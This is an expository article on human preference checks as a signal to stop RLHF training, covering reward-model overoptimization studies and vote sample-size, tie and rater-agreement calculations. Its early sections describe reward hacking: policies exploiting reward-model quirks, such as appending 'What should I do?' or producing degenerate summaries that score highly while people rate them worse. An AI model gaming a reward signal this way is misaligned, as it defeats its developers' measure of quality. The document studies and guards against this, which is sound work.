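# Human preference evaluations as a signal to stop training: statistical power and cost

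## What is a human preference check, and why would it stop training?

In a human preference check, people compare answers from two saved versions of a language model that is still in training. Each person reads a prompt and an answer from each version, then votes for the better answer. A round of votes on one version is a check. If the newer version loses too often to the older one, the developers have a reason to stop the run or return to the older version.

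Developers need such checks because of how they usually teach a model what people like. A single training run may produce a million answers, too many for people to judge. So developers ask people to compare some tens of thousands of pairs of answers, train a second model to predict the verdicts, and use it to grade everything else. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the second model is called the reward model.

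### From comparisons to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so only differences between scores matter. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A's score is one point higher. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected votes, which in practice raises the scores of answers people chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected.

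Developers then train the language model itself. It produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to limit how far the model drifts from its starting version. The penalty is a coefficient times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Averaged over the trained model's own answers, that logarithm is the KL distance, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. A smaller coefficient lets the model move further to get a higher score.

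The weak point is r, an estimate learned from a limited set of answers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested reward models for summaries of Reddit posts and found some odd errors. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers are not asking for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a human-written summary usually raised the smaller reward model's score. The original scored higher only 34% of the time. The larger reward model undervalued brevity. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

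Such quirks do little harm on ordinary summaries, because few ordinary summaries trigger them. But optimization pushes the language model towards whatever scores high, including the quirks, and the further it pushes, the less the answers resemble the ones people voted on. The score can keep rising while people come to like the answers less. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher score still means better answers by human judgment. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats it as a case of Goodhart's law ("When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") and considers it unavoidable as long as a learned model supplies the reward.

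### The optimization-strength experiment

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect with human labelers. They trained a range of language models with different KL penalties against an early reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons (my sum of the label counts in their appendix). Across three of these language models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.10 to 0.07 to 0.05 raised the final KL distance from 3.8 to 9.4 to 19.0. The most heavily optimized model whose output they print had a KL distance of 250. Labelers compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters, and a model's preference score was the share of comparisons it won.

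Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries first fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. At the highest levels of optimization, the predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' actual preferences. A developer who saw only the reward model's score would have seen improvement throughout.

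The worst summaries are easy to recognize. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a Reddit post in which a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a demand to change a "policy" that the post never mentions. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used much the same wording, including "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still convey the rough gist. Their label counts suggest why the reward model failed. It was trained on summaries written by people and by models that had moved no more than about 3 units of KL distance from their own starting points. At a KL distance of 250, the reward model was scoring a kind of text for which it had no human preference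 labels.

Training against a reward model can still produce good summaries if it doesn't go too far. Training of the final 6.7-billion-parameter model in the same project stopped at a KL distance of 14, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time.

It is hard to derive a stopping rule from this experiment because the error bars cover only one standard error and Stiennon and colleagues do not state how many votes each point rests on. The closest available figures are for the labels they later used to train the next reward model, which include 981, 215 and 208 comparisons with human-written summaries for the three models above. The plotted points may not rest on those same votes. If a point rested on about 200 votes, its standard error would be roughly 3.5 percentage points, and with 981 votes it would be 1.6 (own calculation, for independent votes near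 an even split). Errors of that size are small enough to show a collapse clearly but too large to show exactly where the decline starts.

The other difficulty is that each point comes from a separate training run with a different penalty. A developer deciding whether to stop has successive checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different moments of a single run. The first good evidence on whether the two kinds of series behave alike came from an experiment without human voters.

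### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how true quality rises and falls with KL distance, and how the shape of that curve depends on the reward model's size and the amount of data behind it. Human votes were too expensive for this, because neighbouring points differ so little that each needs many votes, and fitting a curve takes many points. Measuring one win rate to within a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 votes, so a single curve with 20 points would take 50,000 (own rough calculation, same assumptions as before). The entire comparison dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released for Reddit posts has 64,832 comparisons.

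So the researchers replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained the language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Gold scores required only computing time, so the researchers could collect as many as they liked.

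For reinforcement learning, this formula described the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The bracket is the gain per unit of d, which starts high and shrinks as d grows, at a rate set by β. Once log d exceeds α/β, the model is worse than it was before training. The curve has a single peak before that point, and the peak's location strongly affects how late a check can safely be run. Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A bigger reward model therefore delays and softens the decline. The formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and it gives quality in reward units, which still have to be converted into votes.

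When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in the same experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the model settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run would. If that holds generally, Stiennon's series of separately trained models can stand in for a series of checkpoints. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, so this equivalence is plausible but not established.

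The method cannot measure how far the gold model itself departs from human preferences. Gao and colleagues worry that reward models are substantially correlated with one another and that labels can differ from what people really want. The correlation would presumably make the measured damage too small, since a proxy and a gold model that share a flaw will both overrate the same bad answers.

Later work has mostly confirmed the hump. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's votes to measure quality. Gao's formula fitted the resulting win rates, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula deserves less trust than the general shape. In many of the runs, the best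 checkpoint came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the usual remedy for overoptimization, which is to collect fresh comparisons on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's scores narrowed over four rounds. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained in every design tested.

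Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the effect of the number of comparisons M, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. (A fit on log M itself did almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992.) Under either fit, each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data already collected, so a developer can't expect to solve the problem by collecting more training comparisons. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they left tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

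*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the sharpest recent case of decline, in story-writing models trained against reward models that compare two stories and output a verdict in text. In one run, the writer's rating from a gold evaluator peaked at 803 Elo and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the version at step 460 would win about 15% of comparisons with the best one (own calculation). Other runs declined much less, and the reward models' test accuracy did not predict which. Reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced writers with a lower peak rating.

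A developer can't avoid human evaluation by stopping at a fixed KL distance, because α and β differ from one setup to the next and estimating them requires measurements of true quality. Lambert describes a cheaper check from 2022 work by Bai and colleagues, in which the developer splits the comparisons in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimizes against one and tracks the score from the other. In that experiment, the gains stopped carrying over to the second reward model after about 150,000 training samples. The check is worth running, but it misses any error that both halves of the data teach, and finding those errors requires asking people.

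### Continue, stop or go back

A human preference check on a live training run compares the current checkpoint with a reference checkpoint from earlier in the run. Both checkpoints answer every prompt in a batch. Raters see each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced which, and vote for the one they prefer or for a tie. The current checkpoint's win rate is its share of the votes, excluding ties. The drop, δ, is how far that win rate falls below 50%, so a win rate of 45% is a drop of 5 percentage points, or δ = 0.05.

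Stiennon and colleagues compared every model with the same human-written summaries. For a stopping decision, comparing the two checkpoints directly is better because the result has the sampling noise of one measurement instead of two. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared checkpoints this way, but with votes from GPT-4o instead of people, on the grounds that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run.

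If the reference is always the previous checkpoint, a slow decline can go unnoticed. If ten successive checkpoints each win 49% of comparisons against the one before, the last wins only about 40% against the checkpoint where the decline began (own calculation, under the Bradley–Terry model). An older checkpoint that did well in earlier votes is a safer reference.

After the votes come in, the developers can do one of three things:

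- **Continue**, if the votes give no sign of a drop.
- **Stop**, which means halting the run where it is. This makes sense when the current checkpoint merely ties with a much earlier one, so that further training is buying nothing, or when the result looks bad enough to justify more votes before spending more compute.
- **Go back**, which means discarding everything since the reference checkpoint and either keeping that checkpoint as the final model or restarting from it with a new reward model or a stronger penalty.

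In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, models that continued training from an overoptimized state often failed to recover, even with a retrained reward model. Resetting to the starting model each round was the most robust choice. Their language model had only 410 million parameters, and resetting to the very beginning is more drastic than returning to a good checkpoint halfway through. Still, the results are a reason to save checkpoints often and be willing to return to them, even though doing so discards some training.

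Votes are a sample, so any rule for acting on them will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a team collects 100 votes and decides in advance to treat 41 or fewer wins for the current checkpoint as a signal to stop. If the two checkpoints are equally good, chance alone will produce this signal about 4% of the time, which is a false alarm. If the current checkpoint's true win rate has dropped 10 points to 40%, the rule will signal a stop 62% of the time, which is its power against a 10-point drop. In the other 38% of cases, the team continues with a worse model, which is a missed drop.

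| True win rate | Drop | Chance of a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 4% (false alarm) |
| 48% | 2 points | 10% |
| 45% | 5 points | 24% |
| 40% | 10 points | 62% |
| 35% | 15 points | 91% |

*Own calculation from the binomial distribution, assuming 100 independent votes with no ties.*

Statistical power depends on the size of the drop. The rule above would almost never miss a collapse like the one in Raychev's story-writing run, but it would miss a 5-point drop three times out of four. A stricter threshold, such as 38 wins, would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real drops, and a looser one would do the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires more votes. Detecting a 5-point drop 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate takes about six times as many votes as this team collected.

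## How many votes does it take to detect a given drop?

The 100-vote rule misses a 5-point drop three times out of four, and only more votes can lower that miss rate without causing more false alarms. The number needed can be calculated from how much an average of coin flips varies.

### The sample-size formula

If each vote for the current checkpoint counts as 1 and each vote for the reference checkpoint counts as 0, the average of the votes is the observed win rate. When the true win rate is p, a single vote has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% and still 0.24 at p = 40%. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, so the observed win rate has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). This is 5 percentage points for 100 votes and 2.5 for 400.

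The false alarm rate sets the threshold. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so a team that accepts a 5% false alarm rate signals a stop when the observed win rate over n votes is more than 1.645 standard deviations, or 1.645/(2√n), below 50%.

The power fixes how far below the threshold the true win rate has to lie. If the current checkpoint has dropped by δ, the observed win rate varies around 50% − δ. It lands below the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold is 0.842 standard deviations above that value. The drop has to cover both distances:

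δ = (1.645 + 0.842) / (2√n)

Write z_α for the multiplier that belongs to the false alarm rate and z_power for the one that belongs to the power. Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_α + z_power)² / (4δ²)

The calculations below assume a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. Detecting a drop of δ then takes n ≈ 1.55/δ² votes, so a drop half as large takes four times as many.

| Drop | Votes, standard test | Signal if the observed win rate is below | Votes, two-sided test with 90% power |
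|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 43.4% | 263 |
| 5 points | 618 | 46.7% | 1,050 |
| 3 points | 1,720 | 48.0% | 2,920 |
| 2 points | 3,860 | 48.7% | 6,570 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 49.3% | 26,300 |

*Own calculation from the formula, rounded, for independent votes without ties.*

*Power calculation for sign test*, a function for the statistics language R, uses the same normal approximation as this formula and cites a 1987 paper by Noether for it. The formula slightly underestimates the votes needed for small checks, because votes come in whole numbers. For a 10-point drop, an exact binomial calculation gives about 158 votes instead of 155. The formula also assumes that votes are independent, which is not always true, and that a single test is run on a number of votes fixed in advance. Tests that can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, like those in Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues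 (2026), *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, need a different calculation.

The last column of the table matters when comparing figures from different publications. A two-sided test covers improvements as well as drops and splits the 5% between the two directions, which raises z_α from 1.645 to 1.960 and the constant from 1.55 to 1.96. Also raising power from 80% to 90% increases z_power from 0.842 to 1.282 and the constant to 2.63. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) recommends a constant of 2.63 for planning. An improvement is no reason to stop a run, so a one-sided test is enough here. The higher power may well be worth the extra votes, though, because going from 80% to 90% with a one-sided test takes 39% more votes and halves the number of missed drops.

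A team with a fixed budget of n votes can rearrange the formula to find the smallest drop it could detect. This is about 1.24/√n, or 12 points for 100 votes, 5.6 points for 500 and 2.8 points for 2,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this the minimum detectable effect and suggests calculating it before deciding whether an evaluation is worth running.

Miller's formula is more general because it uses the variance of the score difference in place of the 1/4. In one example, that variance is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point difference with a two-sided test at 80% power takes 969 questions. With a vote's variance of 1/4, it would take about 2,180 (own calculation). Votes are noisy data because they are all-or-nothing, so a vote doesn't record when one answer was only slightly better.

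### How large are real differences?

A team may need a dozen votes or ten thousand, depending on the size of the drop it wants to detect. By the formula, about 13 votes would be enough to detect the collapse in Raychev's story-writing run, because the drop was so large. Earlier work on human evaluation suggests that people routinely plan for larger differences than they get.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings, taken from papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. Of the experiments, 69% tested 100 items or fewer. The researchers then simulated similar experiments, using the variation among raters and items in several large datasets. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, usually fell short of 80% power unless the better system scored at least 0.2 higher on a scale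 from 0 to 1. These experiments used ratings rather than votes between two answers, so the numbers don't apply directly to preference votes, but testing about 100 items is probably common there too.

Card and colleagues also warn that small experiments exaggerate effects. Under the earlier rule for 100 votes, a signal requires 41 wins or fewer, an observed drop of at least 9 points. If the true drop is 5 points, every signal overstates it, and the average signal shows a drop of about 11 points (own calculation). A team that returns to an earlier checkpoint because of such a signal may be right to do so but still greatly overestimate the harm from training.

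Machine translation offers a much larger sample. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) studied 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 600 ratings per system on a 100-point scale. In nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, the typical difference between two systems was too small for the evaluations to detect reliably. For English to French, the typical difference was 1.2 points, and the smallest difference detected reliably was 3.8. Wei and colleagues estimated that a notable gain in power would take at least two to three times as many ratings, and that statistical methods for reducing noise would mostly cut the number of ratings needed by about a fifth.

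Lee provides the most direct evidence for preference votes on chatbots, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Lee discarded ties and kept the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 remaining votes. A pair's margin is the distance of its win rate from 50%, and the formula with the constant 2.63 converts each margin into a budget.

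Most pairs turned out to be easy. The median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But 6 of the 34 pairs were within 10 points of even. Their median margin was 7.2 points, which implies 506 votes. Lee also drew repeated samples from the real votes to see how often a test would find the difference, and for the closest pairs even hundreds of votes were often too few. (Spreading the votes over prompts more cleverly would not have helped much, by a theorem of Lee's, if all types of prompt are about equally informative.)

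Only six of the 34 pairs were close, so even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share of close pairs could be anywhere from about 8% to 34% (own calculation, 95% interval). The vote budgets are even less certain, because each depends on the square of an estimated margin. At 200 votes, a measured margin of 7.2 points has a standard error of 3.5 points. The budget for that margin is 506 votes, but it would be about 230 if the margin were one standard error higher and about 1,900 if it were one standard error lower.

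The pairs aren't a random sample either. According to Lee, pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes and so pass the 200-vote cut-off, which makes close pairs look rarer than they are. The bias is probably much worse for checkpoints, because Chatbot Arena mostly matches models from different companies, whereas two neighbouring checkpoints from one run share nearly all their training. We can therefore infer very little about checkpoints from the 32-point median. The 7-point margins of the closest pairs are a better guide, but even they may be too large.

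Lee compares these results with human votes on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed, curated set of prompts, and concludes that curated prompts produce larger margins and so need fewer votes. The margins Lee reports don't support this:

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 32.1 points | 28.5 points |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 8.2 points | 4.7 points |
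| Pairs within 10 points of even | 6 (18%) | 3 (20%) |
| Median margin of those pairs | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Votes those pairs need | 506 | 1,878 |

*Figures from Lee, for a two-sided test with 90% power.*

On every line, MT-Bench is no easier than Chatbot Arena, though with so few pairs the differences mean little. But Lee reports one comparison in which MT-Bench does better, with both datasets cut to 50 or 100 votes per pair. The number of samples suggests that this comparison included well over 100 Chatbot Arena pairs instead of the 34, so the result may reflect a different mix of models.

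Lee's proposed explanation is that win rates vary about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as they do on curated prompts. But nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt has just one vote for a given pair of models, so its win rate is either 0% or 100%, and the measured variation between prompts includes ordinary voting noise. Curated prompts may still help, but this comparison is not good evidence that they do.

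A small sample of votes can reliably detect a large difference between models, but not a small one. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) suggests that far fewer votes suffice than the formula requires. Shaib and colleagues had people rank news summaries from three models on 100 articles per dataset, then drew 1,000 smaller samples from these rankings. Samples of 50 always picked the same winner as the full 100. GPT-4 beat StableLM 79% of the time, and by the formula a 29-point margin takes only about 18 votes to detect. But FlanT5 and StableLM split 54 to 46, which 100 votes can't distinguish from an even split, so a smaller sample could agree with the full 100 and still be wrong. If the true split is 54 to 46, a fresh sample of 50 votes puts the wrong model ahead 24% of the time (own calculation). The result is still useful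 to a team that only wants protection against a collapse.

For a stopping decision, it makes more sense to set δ to the smallest drop that would justify discarding the training since the reference checkpoint than to estimate δ from a pilot. That drop depends on what the training cost and who will use the model, so a pilot can't determine it. Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and putting the observed margin into the formula. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% in 50 votes leads to a required sample of 731 votes. But a win rate from 50 votes has a standard error of 7 points, so the true margin could easily be 13 points, which takes about 150 votes to detect, or zero, in which case there is no difference to detect.

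### When a check gives no signal

The absence of a signal from 100 votes is weak evidence that the model is unharmed. A check of this size gives no signal 96% of the time when the checkpoints are equally good and 76% of the time when the current one has dropped by 5 points. If a team thought these two cases equally likely before the vote, seeing no signal should raise its estimate of the chance of no drop from 50% to only 56%. With 618 votes, seeing no signal would raise it to 83% (own calculation, considering only these two possibilities).

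Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, makes the same point about public leaderboards. The study divides the number of questions in a benchmark by the number the sample-size formula requires for the observed gap between two models. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs had ratios below 1. Kotawala stresses that a low ratio does not mean the two models are equal.

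A confidence bound is more informative than a statement that the test gave no signal. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is the observed drop plus about 1.645/(2√n), where n is the number of votes. If the current checkpoint wins 46 of 100 votes, the observed drop is 4 points and the test gives no signal, but the bound is 12 points. With a 50–50 split, the bound is 8 points for 100 votes and 3.3 points for 618.

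*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the slightly more complicated Wilson interval because the simple interval is unreliable for win rates near 0% or 100%. The two are nearly the same when the win rate is close to 50%. For 46 wins in 100, the Wilson bound on the drop is 12.0 points and the simple bound is 12.2.

The bound also allows a stricter rule, under which the run continues only if the upper bound on the drop is below, say, 5 points. The team then has to show that the model is unharmed, instead of waiting for proof of harm. Ruling out a 5-point drop takes the same 618 votes if the checkpoints are equally good and the team wants an 80% chance of continuing, because the calculation is the same with the two error rates swapped. With only 100 votes, the strict rule would let an unharmed checkpoint continue just 24% of the time (own calculation), so a team running a small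 check risks either stopping good runs under this rule or continuing bad ones under the looser rule.

### Ties

The counts so far include only decisive votes. If raters call a tie on a share t of the prompts, the team needs n/(1 − t) verdicts to get n decisive ones. Planning tools may not account for ties. Hoover notes in *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure* that the usual software and textbook methods for this kind of test apply only when there are no neutral outcomes.

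Lee found a median tie rate, t, of 11% for the well-sampled Chatbot Arena pairs and 21% for those within 10 points of even. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 30% to 40% in three datasets from the same platform, covering text chat, web search and questions about images. Getting the 618 decisive votes needed to detect a 5-point drop takes about 780 verdicts at a tie rate of 21% and 1,030 at 40%.

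The two studies also differ on what makes ties more likely. Lee found more ties between closely matched models. Tang and colleagues, who looked at individual votes instead of averages per pair, found that the gap between two models' ratings hardly mattered. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on prompts with an objective answer. Neighbouring checkpoints will often give nearly the same answer to such prompts, so a team should probably plan for a tie rate at the upper end of the range.

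Tang and colleagues tested whether dropping ties loses useful information in rating systems, which normally treat a tie as a sign that two models are equal. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, even though those later votes included ties.

A common alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the approach of earlier work on Chatbot Arena. When Lee recalculated the margins this way, the implied budget for a pair near the close end of the range rose by about 60%. Most of that increase is an artefact of keeping the variance in the formula at 1/4, because half-wins shrink both the margin and the variance by the factor 1 − t. With the right variance, both methods require n/(1 − t) verdicts for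 small drops (own calculation).

Removing the tie button increases the number of votes needed. If raters who see no difference have to choose anyway and pick at random, their votes add noise and pull the win rate towards 50%. At a tie rate of 30%, detecting a 5-point drop among decisive votes then takes about 1,260 verdicts instead of 880 (own calculation).

A high tie rate also changes what a drop means. With 40% ties and a 5-point drop, people prefer the older checkpoint on 33 of every 100 prompts, prefer the newer one on 27, and see no difference on the other 40.

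### Direct comparison or a common opponent

Developers often compare each model with one fixed opponent rather than comparing two checkpoints directly. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used human-written summaries as the opponent. In one experiment in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a language model judge compared every model with an older one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, 700 times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a fixed baseline so that the win rates of different models are comparable. However, detecting a drop this way takes many more votes than comparing the two checkpoints directly.

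To work out the price, one needs a rule that connects the three win rates involved. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one, with a single strength x for each checkpoint in place of the reward model's score for each answer:

P(i beats j) = σ(x_i − x_j)

Ameli and colleagues trace the Bradley-Terry model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Under this model, odds multiply, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 3 to 1.

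Now let the current checkpoint be weaker than the reference checkpoint by a small amount Δ. In a direct comparison, its win rate falls below 50% by δ ≈ Δ/4, because the curve σ has a slope of 1/4 at its midpoint. Writing z for z_α + z_power, the sample-size formula becomes

n_direct ≈ z² / (4δ²) = 4z² / Δ²

Against a common opponent that both checkpoints beat with a probability of about w, the slope of the curve is w(1 − w). The two win rates therefore differ by only w(1 − w)Δ. If each checkpoint receives m votes, the variance of the measured difference is 2w(1 − w)/m, since both measurements contribute noise. Detecting the difference requires

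w(1 − w)Δ = z √(2w(1 − w)/m)

and solving for the total number of votes, 2m, gives

n_common ≈ 4z² / (w(1 − w)Δ²)

The common-opponent design thus needs 1/(w(1 − w)) times as many votes as the direct one. At w = 50%, the ratio is 4. Splitting the votes between two measurements doubles the number needed, and adding up the noise of the two measurements doubles it again. At w = 80%, the ratio is 6.25, because a strong checkpoint wins most comparisons whether or not it has become slightly worse.

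Medical statisticians know the factor of 4 well, because trials often compare two drugs with a placebo rather than with each other. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, calculate that 4,000 patients, half of them in trials of each drug against the common comparator, provide the same precision as 1,000 patients in trials that compare the drugs directly. In language model evaluation, *Language Model Council* (2024) ranked models against a shared reference model and found that an uncompetitive reference separated the best models poorly. It concluded that the reference should have a mix of wins and losses. An opponent that is evenly matched at the start of a training run may not stay so, because the model improves.

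Votes against a common opponent can be reused. Once the reference checkpoint has had its own check, its votes against the opponent already exist, so the only new votes to pay for are those on the current checkpoint. By Thorlund and Mills's formula, an indirect comparison with n₁ votes on one side and n₂ on the other is worth n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) direct votes when the opponent is evenly matched.

| Win rate against the opponent | Total votes, both checkpoints | New votes if the reference has as many | New votes if the reference has unlimited votes |
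|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,470 | 1,240 | 618 |
| 70% | 2,940 | 1,470 | 736 |
| 80% | 3,860 | 1,930 | 966 |
| 90% | 6,870 | 3,430 | 1,720 |

*Own calculation for a 5-point drop with the standard test. A direct comparison takes 618 new votes. Assumes the Bradley–Terry model and no correlation between the two checkpoints' results.*

Reusing old votes halves the number of new votes needed for a single check if both checkpoints have the same number of votes. A very large stock of old votes can at best reduce the new votes needed to the number for a direct comparison, and only when the opponent is evenly matched. Ten checks against an evenly matched opponent, with the same number of votes for every checkpoint, take about 13,600 votes in total, compared with 6,180 for ten direct comparisons.

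Reusing votes also repeats their sampling error in every comparison. If the reference checkpoint's measured win rate is 2 points too high by chance, every later checkpoint will appear to have dropped 2 points more than it has.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints can recover some of the rest. When the checkpoints tend to win and lose on the same prompts, the noise they share cancels out of the difference between them. Miller recommends analysing evaluations this way wherever possible and calls the gain "free". On the 40 leaderboard pairs that Kotawala studied, it cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. A reduction of that size would lower the ratio for an even opponent from 4 to about 1.9. But the leaderboard scored answers as right or wrong, and those scores are probably more correlated than votes from different people on different pairs of answers.

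The indirect design also assumes that a single strength per checkpoint explains all the results, and extra votes don't help if that assumption is wrong. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concludes that comparisons with a fixed opponent can't produce reliable rankings when the judge has such preferences. The judges in that study were language models, but people may also have circular preferences when answers differ in more than one respect. For example, an overoptimized checkpoint might beat a terse opponent by being thorough but lose to an earlier checkpoint that was thorough without the padding. A direct vote between the two checkpoints measures that loss whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds.

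A team can get most of the benefits of both designs by comparing every checkpoint directly with the same reference checkpoint. Each vote then counts in full toward detecting a drop from the reference. The reference is also a common opponent for all the later checkpoints, and usually a fairly evenly matched one, so the team can compare any two of them without collecting new votes. If the team has already collected 618 votes comparing each of the two with the reference, the indirect comparison is worth about 309 direct votes, enough to detect a drop of 7 points between them.

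## How much does disagreement among raters add?

The sample-size formula treats every vote as an independent flip of a slightly biased coin. Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. In the final evaluations by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Whether a check needs extra votes to make up for this disagreement depends on how the team defines a drop.

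### Two meanings of a drop

If a 5-point drop means that the current checkpoint would win 45% of raters' votes, disagreement among raters doesn't increase the number of votes needed to detect it, as long as a team collects one vote on each of many randomly chosen prompts. At one extreme, raters are unanimous about every pair of answers, and the current checkpoint has the preferred answer on 45% of prompts. At the other, every pair splits the raters 45 to 55, so two raters agree barely more often than chance. In both cases, each vote goes to the current checkpoint with a probability of 45%, and detecting the drop takes 618 votes.

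The calculation changes if the team has in mind an error-free verdict, such as the one a careful expert would reach with unlimited time. Suppose the current checkpoint deserves to win on a share 1/2 − δ of the prompts, and each rater independently gets the verdict wrong with probability e. The current checkpoint's expected win rate is then

(1/2 − δ)(1 − e) + (1/2 + δ)e = 1/2 − (1 − 2e)δ

If raters err at rate e, the visible drop shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the visible drop, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

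The team can't observe e directly, but it can work it out from the agreement rate, a. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a = (1 − e)² + e², which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

The votes needed therefore rise by a factor of 1/(2a − 1). At 73% agreement, e is 16%, a true 5-point drop appears as a 3.4-point drop in the votes, and detecting it takes 2.2 times as many votes, or about 1,340. At 65% agreement, the factor is 3.3. A team that sets its 5-point limit in terms of votes and then applies this factor counts the same disagreement twice and, at 73% agreement, collects about 700 votes it doesn't need.

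The error model assumes that raters are equally likely to be wrong about every pair, which is doubtful. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two comparisons from Stiennon's dataset with 22 votes each. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, two similar summaries of a post about a road trip, and agreed unanimously on the other. If every rater had the 17% error rate that 72% agreement implies, an 11–11 split would occur about three times in 10,000 (own calculation). Gooding and Mansoor picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how common such splits are, but the even split is hard to explain as eleven raters making a mistake.

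If errors are concentrated on some pairs, the multiplier is larger than 1/(2a − 1). In the worst case, raters are unanimous on some pairs and choose at random on the rest. The multiplier is then 1/(2a − 1)², or 4.7 when agreement (a) is 73% (own calculation, assuming the drop is spread evenly over the pairs).

Some disagreement looks like error. Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the comparison, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion can correct oversights, though it can also make people conform.

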